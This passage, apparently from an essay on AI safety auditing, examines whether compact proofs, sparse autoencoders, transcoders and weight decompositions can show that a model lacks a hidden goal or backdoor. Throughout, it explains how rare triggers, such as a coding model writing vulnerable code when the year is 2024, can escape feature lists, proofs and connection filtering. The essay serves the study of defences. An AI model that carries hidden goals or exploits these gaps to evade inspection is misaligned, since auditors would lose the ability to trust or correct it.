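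The paths in this split add up exactly to the model's output, so they are guaranteed to leave nothing out. A list of features from a sparse autoencoder can miss something without anyone noticing, because the autoencoder only approximates the model's activations.

The tables alone do not determine how the model behaves, because the attention shares depend on all four numbers together. This is the composition problem again, and Gross and colleagues proved a theorem that solves it in this case. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other two are $x$ and $y$, both below 50. The model errs if some wrong answer scores higher than 50 does. The theorem shows that attention's contribution to the wrong answer's lead for the mixed pair $(x, y)$ always lies between its contributions for $(x, x)$ and $(y, y)$. If the model passes with $x$ twice and with $y$ twice, it therefore passes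 with one of each. There are 50 possible doubles and 2,500 possible pairs, so 50 checks cover all 2,500 pairs. The proof assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, so the orders don't have to be checked separately.

Each check covers one choice of the largest number, the last number and one other, so the number of checks grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. For four numbers, their algorithm requires 178,816 checks, or about one for every 94 possible inputs. The saving in computation is far greater because the checks can reuse the tables once they are calculated.

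A still shorter proof cannot check every set of three, so it has to treat some of the choices separately and assume the worst case for each. The table shows the average results for the 151 models.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Inputs without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | none |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.31% | 787,000 |
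| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% | 5 million |

The brute-force figure is the models' actual accuracy. The two shorter proofs are much cheaper, but they guarantee less than is true.

### Why unexplained noise weakens the guarantee

A proof loses accuracy whenever it combines worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on some choice $y$. When $y$ is 1, the first term is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. When $y$ is 2, the first is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The sum is never below 9. But a proof that minimizes each term separately takes 0 from the case where $y$ is 1 and −1 from the case where $y$ is 2, so it shows only that the sum is at least −1.

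Someone who knows that the second term depends mostly on $y$ can prove a better bound by adding that term's average for each $y$ to the first term before taking any minimum. The combined term is then 10 in both cases and the leftover variation is at worst −1, so the proof guarantees at least 9. Gross and colleagues used this trick in the sub-cubic proof, where it raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%. They knew where to apply it because they had worked out which parts of the model vary with which numbers.

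Such tricks still leave a part of the model that nobody understands, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. In the attention table, for example, one pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, so replacing the table with this pattern alone causes only a small error. However, the table is a product of four matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the four small errors would combine in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

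Errors in a network seem to cancel much of the time. If 100 independent errors each push a score up or down by 1, the typical total is about 10, but the worst case is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show that the errors will cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why they do. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of the typical case. Such estimates could help predict average accuracy, but they are poorly suited to hidden triggers, because a trigger may be an input on which many small effects push the same way.

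Even in a model this small, the choice of bound can greatly change the accuracy a proof guarantees. In one version of the sub-cubic proof, the researchers simplified the path from the last number to the output and used a general-purpose bound on what the simplification left out. The guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%, or about 57 inputs. A bound tailored to the differences between answers' scores, which determine the output, brought it back up to 63.3%.

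A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken a guarantee but not make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test explanations that researchers found by other methods. A program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true performance with little computation.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this test to a disagreement. Researchers had published two incompatible accounts of how small networks learn the operations of finite groups, which are mathematical structures such as the ways of reordering five objects. The paper turned both accounts and a new one into proofs. The new account gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs, and the paper argues that neither earlier account fully explained the networks'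 behaviour. This should worry anyone who relies on an inspector's judgement, because both earlier accounts came from specialists studying tiny networks in detail.

### Looking for a trigger among the uncertified inputs

In the largest-of-four task, the cubic proof guarantees 95.31% accuracy for an average model, which leaves about 787,000 inputs uncertified. A backdoor may need only one input, and any of these could be its trigger. To rule out even a single wrong answer from the percentage alone, a proof would have to guarantee more than 99.99999% accuracy.

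Besides a percentage, the cubic proof shows which inputs it certifies. It groups inputs by their largest number, their last number and how many of the remaining numbers are smaller than the largest. Within each group, it records which smaller numbers pass the check. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and two others are below 50. If 47 of the 50 smaller numbers pass, the proof certifies every input in the group whose two other numbers are both among those 47. The 50 can be in any of the first three places, so the proof certifies $3 \times 47^2 = 6{,}627$ of the group's 7,500 inputs. An auditor can list the other 873, which are exactly the inputs where at least one of those two numbers fails the check.

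The auditor could then run the model on every uncertified input. This would take about a twentieth of the computation of the brute-force check and would settle the question just as completely. If someone had altered the model to give a wrong answer only to the input 17, 3, 58, 22, that input would be among the uncertified ones, since the proof certifies only inputs that the model gets right. An average model makes about 13,400 mistakes in total, so only about one uncertified input in 59 would be a real error.

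For this small task, checking parts can replace most of the checking of inputs, and ordinary testing can cover the rest. The 95.31% figure does not imply that a trigger could escape an auditor who uses the proof this way.

The method stops working when the inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues also trained models to find the largest of 20 numbers. Checking these by brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as it took to train OpenAI's GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes. But the remaining 11.6% contains about $1.5 \times 10^{35}$ inputs, and a computer that tried $10^{18}$ of them a second would need almost 5 billion years to test them all. The auditor can still describe the uncertified inputs exactly, and a more refined proof might certify many of them in groups.

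These proofs also need a score that a program can compute. An auditor might be able to define one for a particular type of insecure code, but not for having a hidden goal. A perfect proof about insecure code would rule out goals that the model could achieve only by writing that type of code, but no others.

### From toy tasks to language models

The narrow scope of the theorem behind the cubic proof may be a bigger obstacle to using such proofs on larger models than the length of the inputs. The number of steps in the proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the input length. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, that comes to about $10^{21}$ steps, ignoring constant factors. This is less computation than training GPT-3 took, and it would cover $10^{5000}$ inputs. However, the theorem applies to models with a single attention layer, on tasks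 that involve picking out one element of the input. Language models have many layers, with MLPs between them, and perform a much wider range of tasks.

Depth is a problem because errors in one layer feed into the next. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to build a proof for a model with many layers out of a crosscoder's features. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ be a bound on how far the crosscoder's version of layer $\ell$ can be from the real one. Then the proof can use

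$$\varepsilon_\ell = K_\ell\, \varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \tau_\ell$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most that layer $\ell$ can magnify a difference in its input, and $\tau_\ell$ is the new error that arises in that layer, including the error from treating interacting features as separate. Suppose that each layer can at most triple a difference. After 30 layers, the proof has to allow for an early error that has grown by a factor of $3^{30}$, or about 200 trillion, although real errors may grow hardly at all. For TinyStories-Instruct-33M, the method gives informative bounds within a single MLP layer but none for the model as a whole.

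The main advantage of basing compact proofs on crosscoders is that the process could be automated. Earlier compact proofs needed a person to devise a new argument for each kind of model and task, whereas a crosscoder could in principle supply the explanation for any model. People may soon have to do less of this work anyway, since AI tools can already help write and check proofs. But writing proofs faster does not by itself tighten the bounds, which requires either a better understanding of the model or a model whose errors are easier to bound.

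Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded errors for one small region of inputs at a time. They started with a sentence and constructed a region covering the versions of it in which synonyms replace some of the words. They used verification software to bound how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction could be from the real activations of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, anywhere in that region. With standard autoencoders the bounds were loose, especially in later layers. Attacks that searched for bad cases found large errors there too, so the software was not the only cause. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the bound on its error by about 90%.

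Such bounds matter because an inspector reads the autoencoder's features, not the model itself. In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, the most active features for a sentence about growing a pathogen concern biological cultures. After a slight rewording that keeps the meaning, the most active features concern workplace culture, so an inspector who relied on them would let the request through. Some of this instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases when the researchers replaced a single word with a synonym.

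To get from single layers to a whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately and then chaining the results. Each block gets a set of allowed inputs, and the software calculates a set that contains every output the block could produce from them. If that output set fits inside the next block's allowed inputs, the two guarantees can be combined. If this works for every block, the guarantee covers the whole model. This would solve the composition problem, since nobody would have to consider all the blocks at once. It does not work yet, even for GPT-2, because the allowed set at the sixth layer is about five times too small.

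Even a complete chain would cover only one sentence and its close variants. For the coding model with a year trigger, a guarantee about a prompt containing 2023, and about versions of it with synonyms swapped in, would not extend to the same prompt with 2024. An auditor would still have to think of including the other year, and inspecting the parts was supposed to remove that need. Elhage and colleagues made a similar point about methods that analyse features on narrow slices of data, writing that useful safety claims need explanations that hold for the full range of inputs, including inputs unlike the training data.

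Gross and colleagues achieved that range, but only for a model whose parts they could list exactly. For language models, researchers have to work with learned lists of features, and a tight bound on the reconstruction error would not show that such a list is complete. Ladner and Althoff point out that an autoencoder can be faithful to the model and still have too few features to represent something unsafe.

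## Whether the list of parts can be complete

How much a sparse autoencoder's list of features leaves out depends on how the autoencoder learns it.

To make such a list for one layer of the coding assistant, an auditor first decides how many entries it will have, say 16,384, and gives each one a random direction. The auditor then runs the assistant on a large collection of text and records the layer's activations at every token. The autoencoder approximates each recorded activation by combining the directions of a few entries. A training program adjusts the directions slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for perhaps a billion tokens. Finally, a person or another language model labels each entry based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

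The resulting list depends on its length, the text and the random starting directions. For hidden goals, the text is the biggest worry. Training minimises an average over the sampled tokens, so the benefit of giving feature $i$ its own entry is roughly

$$\text{benefit}_i = p_i\, \Delta_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of sampled tokens on which the feature is present and $\Delta_i$ is how much the entry improves the result on those tokens. If two features have the same $\Delta_i$, but one appears on one token in a thousand and the other on one in a million, an entry for the first is worth a thousand times as much. Since the number of entries is fixed, the common feature usually gets one and the rare feature may not. A feature that never appears in the sample has a benefit of exactly zero, so nothing in training creates an entry for it.

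So the auditor faces the same inductive problem as in behavioural testing, except that they now sample activations instead of prompts and hope that the sample includes the relevant feature. If a trigger phrase turns up once in 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, a sample of a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of containing it. The auditor could add suspicious text to the sample, but that again means guessing the trigger.

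The problem is narrower than it is for behavioural tests, because a list can cover situations that the sample did not include. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge entry also responds to pictures, which were not in the sample. An unsampled situation leaves a gap in the list only if it involves a feature that the sample lacks, such as a unit that responds to password code in 2024. Labels can also be incomplete. An entry might respond to legal boilerplate throughout the sample but do something quite different in an unsampled situation, and its label would mention only the boilerplate.

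### How much the lists miss

Researchers usually judge a list by its explained variance, the share of the variation in a layer's activations that it reproduces. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 16,384 entries, of which 64 could be active at a time, on GPT-2. These explained 89.2% of the variance. The other 10.8% could be noise or could contain features with no entry, and the score does not distinguish the two.

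Even the part of the activations that an autoencoder explains may not be divided into the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 entries, one for each feature. To imitate the long tail of rare features in real models, they made some features appear in about one example in 16 and others in only about one in 300,000. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The best design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active entries per token, recovered 43%.

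The features they recovered were almost all common ones, as the benefit formula predicts. This is the worst pattern for an auditor looking for a rare trigger. The test was artificial, and its features were random, unrelated directions, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. But it shows that a list can reproduce most of a layer's activity while omitting most of its features.

Nobody has the correct list of features for a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with handicapped ones. In one handicapped version, each entry's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, against 0.72. Each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning, so I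 would not conclude that sparse autoencoders learn nothing. But because the two kinds scored so similarly, an auditor cannot use these scores to certify that a list contains the model's real features.

### Longer lists and absorbed features

Making the list longer reduces the reconstruction error, but even a very long list can be incomplete. When Templeton and colleagues published their list of 34 million entries in 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet could still state facts for which they had found no entry, and they suspected that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, shows that adding entries can also make designs without a built-in hierarchy worse at isolating individual concepts.

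Feature splitting occurs when a longer list replaces a general entry with several specific ones. For example, entries for algebra and geometry may replace a single entry for mathematics. This is often harmless, since an auditor who reads both labels still learns that the model represents mathematics.

Feature absorption is more dangerous because the list still appears to have the general entry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an entry from the language model Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could identify that word's first letter. A separate entry for "short" represented that information instead. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from this second entry's direction, the entry no longer significantly affected the model's spelling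 of the word.

This happens because training penalises the total strength of the active entries. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the activation for the word "short" is their sum. If each direction has its own entry, both entries have strength 1, for a total of 2. A single entry pointing halfway between them reproduces the activation with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Because the penalty is lower, training favours the single entry and turns off the general "starts with S" entry for this word.

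Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in longer lists and in lists with fewer entries active at once, and they think their measure underestimates it. Suppose the coding assistant's list has an entry for vulnerable code, and an auditor shows that this entry plays no part in writing new code. The assistant could still write vulnerable code with, say, one encryption library if a more specific entry for that library has absorbed the concept.

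Training can also merge specific concepts into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derived a formula for when this saves more than it costs. In their setup, apple, banana and pear share a "fruit" direction of length 1, and each adds its own direction of length $\alpha$. If $k$ of them are present and each active entry costs $\lambda$, separate entries cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single fruit entry costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. So the single entry is at least as cheap when

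$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and 0.33 for four. An autoencoder with a penalty of 0.4 would therefore do better to separate two fruits but merge four. The formula compares only full separation with full merging, and a trained autoencoder can mix them. In tests on artificial data, trained autoencoders switched between separating and merging at about the predicted threshold in 12 of 16 settings.

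The threshold depends on the size of a difference, not its importance. Accidentally and deliberately vulnerable code might differ only slightly in the activations, but an auditor would care about that difference more than almost anything on the list.

Newer designs reduce these problems. A Matryoshka autoencoder contains nested lists, and each shorter list must reconstruct the activations by itself, which encourages general entries to stay general. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that even these lists can contain redundant entries or entries that combine several concepts.

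### A different list from each random start

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can produce different lists of features, which shouldn't happen if a model has one correct list and the autoencoders find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the starting directions. In lists of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one list had a close match in the other. For a shorter list from a much smaller model, the share was 42%.

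Some of the unmatched entries are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in the other list seems to respond to short groups of characters inside longer words. An auditor who trained only the second autoencoder would not know that the entry for country names was missing.

Training several autoencoders and combining their lists makes the result more complete, but only slowly. With nine lists of about 33,000 entries each, about 35% of the entries in a typical list had no match in the other eight, which leaves roughly 100,000 entries found only once. Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to the trend and found that it levels off above zero, so training more autoencoders would probably keep adding new entries. The entries that were active least often were also the least likely to appear in another list.

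Gerasimov and colleagues give a more reassuring account of this instability. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer and found that 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders' lists, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. An older autoencoder design had almost no unstable entries but explained less of the variance.

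The unstable entries had little effect on the model's predictions, and many of them responded to fragments of words or punctuation. They also lay in much the same region of activation space each time. Similarly, a surveyor can describe the same field with axes running north and east or north-east and north-west. If most instability is of this kind, two lists may differ in individual entries without either missing anything.

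I find this convincing for most unstable entries, but less so for those that represent hidden triggers. Gerasimov and colleagues removed entries and measured the effect on the model's handling of ordinary text, where removing an entry for a rare trigger would change hardly anything. They also found that entries from an untrained GPT-2 with random weights can receive labels that score well. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that an entry corresponds to anything the model has learned.

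### The strong feature hypothesis

Autoencoders fail to find the correct list of features, and there might not be one. The hope of a complete list relies on what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a model computes consists of features stored as directions, and that people can understand each feature on its own. If that is true, a long enough list describes the whole model. There is a lot of evidence for the weaker claim that models store many features this way, but some researchers who build sparse autoencoders have pointed out that this is not evidence that there is nothing else.

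Suppose a model sees circles, triangles and squares, each in red, blue or green. It represents colour and shape separately, so the correct list has six features. An autoencoder with nine entries could instead learn one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "green triangle". These nine entries reconstruct every activation perfectly, and only one needs to be active at a time instead of two, so the penalty favours them. In the extreme case, an autoencoder with a separate entry for every training example would have no reconstruction error, but its list would explain nothing.

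This matters for the argument about bounded search because features were appealing for the enormous number of combinations that a few of them would cover. If the sample contained no green triangles, the list of six features would still cover them, since it has entries for green and for triangles, but the list of combinations would have eight entries and no way to describe a green triangle. A list of combinations records only situations that somebody has already seen, and the auditor had that before opening the model.

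The second part of the hypothesis, that every feature has a meaning on its own, is also doubtful. Programmers often use a counter to track how many times a loop has run. The counter does not correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so someone who looked only at which inputs gave it the value 3 would struggle to see what it was for. A model may well have internal variables like this, and the usual way of labelling entries would mislabel them or leave them unlabelled. Some of what a model knows may also be implicit in the way many parts behave together, with no feature of its own.

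Lists of features are still useful, because an autoencoder can find hundreds of real features even if the strong hypothesis is false. But an auditor who wants to conclude that a goal is absent because it is not on the list needs something close to the strong hypothesis to be true.

### Interference weights

Even a perfect list of features would leave the auditor with the connections between them, which the composition argument needs as well. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain why superposition makes these hard to read. Take the example of five features in two dimensions again, and suppose the network only has to pass each feature on unchanged. It needs five connections, one from each feature to itself. But if $W$ is the matrix that packs the features into two dimensions, the connections that the weights actually produce are the entries of

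$$U = W^\top W$$

which has 25 entries. Five connect a feature to itself. The other twenty come from the overlaps between different arrows, and these are interference weights, connections that exist only because the features have to share space.

Interference weights affect what a model computes, and some researchers suspect that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that they fool a model. But these weights serve no purpose, and the model would generally do its task at least as well without them. An auditor reading the connections from "the year is 2024" would see many interference weights alongside any that serve a purpose.

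Olah and colleagues built a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions and found that its interference weights overlapped in size with its real connections, so an auditor could not separate the two by ignoring everything below some threshold. A more principled test is to remove each connection and see whether the model gets worse, but the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic trains lists with tens of millions of features, and Olah and colleagues worry that it will eventually need billions. A billion features have $10^{18}$ possible connections. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take about 32,000 years, and each test involves running the model on a lot of text.

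One way around this is to study one prompt at a time. An attribution graph shows which features were active on a prompt and how they contributed to the output. Anthropic designed its method for drawing these graphs largely to avoid interference weights. But a graph for one prompt does not describe what the model does on others, so an auditor who relies on graphs still has to choose which prompts to study. Checking the whole model at once requires examining the connections between features directly. Olah and colleagues therefore suggest that whether researchers can ignore interference weights may be "the pivotal question" for this kind of analysis.

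They think the answer is probably yes for alignment, although they are not fully convinced and call the whole note preliminary. Their reasoning seems right for a goal that training has built into a model, since such a goal should use connections that training had a reason to create. It works less well for the claim that a model never writes insecure code on any input, because accidental interference could also produce insecure code.

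The test for separating the two kinds of connection could also miss a backdoor. It counts a connection as real if removing it makes the model noticeably worse on average over sampled text. Removing a connection that matters only when a rare trigger is present would barely change this average, so the test would classify the connection as interference, and an auditor who filtered out interference would discard the backdoor. Approximations that need less compute, which rank connections by their average effect or by how often they have any effect, have the same problem.

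### How much of a model is enough

Finding a deceptive circuit would be strong evidence that a model is deceptive, but it is unclear how much of the model someone has to understand before a failed search counts as evidence that there isn't one. It might be 90%, 99% or 99.99%, and nobody has a principled way to choose. Partly because of this problem, some interpretability researchers who once thought their field could provide highly reliable safeguards had given up that hope by 2025.

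These percentages can refer to different things. A list might explain 99% of the variance in a layer's activations, cover 99% of the features, or preserve 99% of the model's performance. In each case, a backdoor could fit in the remaining 1%. If a model had 34 million features and the auditor understood 99.99% of them, the auditor would still not understand 3,400. The backdoor that combined a year with password code needed only one extra unit.

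The value of a null result, a search that finds nothing, depends on how likely the search was to miss a goal that was there. If $p$ is the probability of a hidden goal before the search and $m$ is the probability of missing it, then after a null result the probability is

$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)}$$

This assumes that the search never raises a false alarm. If $p$ is 10%, finding nothing lowers it to about 5% when the search misses half of all hidden goals, and to about 0.1% when it misses 1%. If goals were equally likely to be anywhere in a model, an auditor who understood 99% of it might reasonably set $m$ at 1%. But existing lists mostly miss rare features, and a goal that has not shown up in ten thousand prompts is more likely than most things to involve rare features. For such a goal $m$ could be 90%, and finding nothing would then lower the probability only from 10% to about 9%.

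The list may still include the parts behind a hidden goal. Models seem to have some clean, understandable structure and a long tail of messy special cases. Deception that works in many situations is a fairly sophisticated capability, so it may well belong to the clean part. A model waiting for an opportunity also has to keep checking whether one has come, and the features it uses to check might be active often enough to be listed. I am therefore more optimistic about finding a general strategic aim than a narrow reflex. But this is a guess about where goals are, and nobody has measured $m$ for goals that arise naturally.

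The amount of work may matter less than it used to, because AI agents could plausibly inspect every entry in a list of millions, which no team of people would do. But they would still miss the parts that the list leaves out.

### The case for complete understanding

Researchers who pursue what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability accept much of this criticism, but argue that if partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures, the field should aim for complete understanding. To get there, they propose measuring how faithful their explanations are, starting with lenient tests and moving to stricter ones as methods improve. They concede that current tools fall far short of that goal. Others would avoid the problem by running only the part of a model that they understand, or by training models to be legible from the start.

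Some newer methods try to explain a model's computation instead of only its activations. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its entries describe what the MLP does. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later MLP. This lets researchers follow a feature through the model without finding it again at each layer.

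Barez and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder. The most probable next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the match exact for any one prompt by adding corrections for the transcoder's errors, but nobody has explained those corrections. The method also takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it does not explain why the model attends to what it does. Training also takes a lot of computing. A set of transcoders for Gemma-2-9B took about 3,800 hours on H100 chips, and for a deep model, doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the size of the set.

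Another approach decomposes the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce a method called VPD, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \text{remainder}$$

Each part reads along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The parts are trained so that only a few are needed on any given input. To check that the others are unnecessary, training searches for the combination of removals that most damages the output, and requires the output to be preserved even then.

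Decomposing the weights has an advantage in completeness over listing features. The parts and the remainder add up exactly to the model's weights, so the weights that implement a backdoor must be somewhere in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues also report less feature splitting than with transcoders. They found parts of attention layers that work across several heads and edited by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. But a backdoor's weights may not form a part of their own. Training determines which parts belong together based on which ones the model needs on sampled text, and the sample may not include a rare trigger.

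The weights alone do not determine a single list of parts, because most matrices can be split up in many ways. For example, the two-dimensional identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, is the sum of one part that copies the north–south component and one that copies the east–west component, but any other pair of perpendicular directions works equally well. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) therefore uses activations to choose among the decompositions, so its result depends even more directly on sampled data.

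Scale is the other obstacle. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million weights, about 15,000 times fewer than a model with $10^{12}$. Cao and colleagues tried VPD on a matrix from Gemma-2-2B and tested the parts by showing a judge model four examples that activated one part and a fifth that activated another. The judge picked out the odd example 20% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 62% for parts found by their own method. They also applied their method to Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, but in each model this evaluation covered only one weight matrix. Their method trains the parts only to reproduce that matrix's output on sampled activations, so the parts no longer have to add up to the original weights.

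## Where a goal is located in a model

A complete list of a model's features would reveal a hidden goal only if a goal can be one of those features. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about what it takes for a system to have a goal, and an inspector would look in different places depending on which answer they accepted.

| What a goal might be | What an inspector would look for | What would show that it is absent |
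|---|---|---|
| An explicit internal representation | A state that stands for the aim and that the model uses to choose what to do | A complete list of states without that one on it |
| A disposition spread over many mechanisms | Mechanisms that together push behaviour towards one result | A proof about what all the mechanisms do in combination |
| A pattern that an observer uses to predict behaviour | An aim that predicts the model's choices better than chance | Choices, across all relevant situations, that the aim does not predict |
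| A property of the model together with its prompt, memory and tools | Instructions, saved notes and surrounding software, as well as weights | A check of every context the system could meet |

An auditor can use a list of a model's internal states to infer that the model lacks a goal only if goals are explicit representations. Such a representation can be spread across many units, an idea that Barez and colleagues trace to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. A pattern across a thousand neurons can still be one entry in the list, provided that the pattern as a whole stands for the goal.

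### A chess program and its queen

In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls a conversation in which the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet none of the rival program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

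Several mechanisms could produce this habit, as the philosopher Robert Cummins showed in *Inexplicit Information* (1986), and they would look very different to an inspector. The program might have a general rule that, in certain circumstances, it should adopt the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. Those circumstances happen to arise early in the game, when that piece is the queen. Cummins sets this case aside as boring because the goal exists explicitly while the program runs. But the case matters to an auditor, who would find only the general rule in the file and would have to play the right opening to see the goal.

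Or the chess program might consider its pieces from the lowest rated to the highest and stop at the first acceptable move. Its designer, thinking of the middle game, might have made aggression a large part of what counts as acceptable. Few early moves are aggressive, so the program rejects the pawn and knight moves and reaches the queen too soon, though none of its rules concerns early queen moves. In another of Cummins's versions, the program has weak tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents respond so that it can protect its knights only by moving the queen. The goal of bringing the queen out early is then "in the environment", and is really the opponent's. Someone who had the whole program but knew nothing about how people play chess could not find it.

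The program might even contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that the program would then believe it should deploy its queen early. In his view, the program represents the position on the board, because it can reason from that information, but it only executes the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We can calculate what its circuits will do, work through its program, or ask what a player who wanted to win would do in its position. The third method is the intentional stance, and Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts its behaviour. "Styles of Mental Representation", an essay in the same book, distinguishes what a system represents explicitly, in a structure that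 some part of it can read, from what it has only tacitly, as know-how. Some know-how has to be tacit, because a system that had to consult a further explicit rule before applying any rule could never apply one.

A coding assistant could have a tacit disposition of this kind. Suppose training rewarded it when hurried reviewers approved its code, and they approved short, simple-looking code most readily. It might then tend to leave out the checks that stop attackers from feeding a program malicious input. Its developer might say that it seems to want security holes in the software, and could use this description to predict where they will be. But the list of the model's features might contain only "short code", "familiar style" and the like. Even if the strong feature hypothesis were true and each of these features had a clear meaning, none of them would be the goal.

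### Targets and plans in small networks

Some networks hold something like a goal in a place where researchers can find and edit it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights, trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Three distances, including the distance between the cheese and the corner, predicted its choice 82% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese.

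About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues saw that 11 of these channels had high values wherever the cheese was. They then took the activations of these 11 channels from one maze and inserted them while the network was solving another. This changed the network's most likely move at a key junction 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. They could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value at the desired spot.

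The control was only partial, because the edited network did not head for some targets, especially those far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found. An auditor who deleted those 11 channels could not conclude that the network had stopped seeking cheese.

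The 11 channels also correspond to the goal the designers intended, not to the corner, which is more like a hidden goal. A general preference for routes up and to the right might produce the corner-seeking without any internal state that represents the corner.

Another problem with calling the cheese channels a goal is that they record where the cheese is, and a network trained to avoid cheese would need that information too. Whether cheese is a goal depends on how later layers use the information. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) generalizes the point by separating concepts, propositions and attitudes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even with a complete proposition, such as "there has been an earthquake", the system could believe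 it, want it or merely suppose it. Chalmers notes that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts, and that it is not obvious they capture attitudes at all.

Planning seems closer to wanting, because a plan selects some future actions and rejects others. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network that had not been given an explicit model of its game. The game was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. To distinguish planning from complicated rules of thumb, Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

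Researchers trained small probes on the internals of a network that plays a box-pushing game. For each square, the probes read whether the player would later step there and from which direction, and other probes did the same for box pushes. Together, the readings often traced connected routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes the network appeared to extend a route, reach a dead end and replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate, as expected if the network uses the extra time to search.

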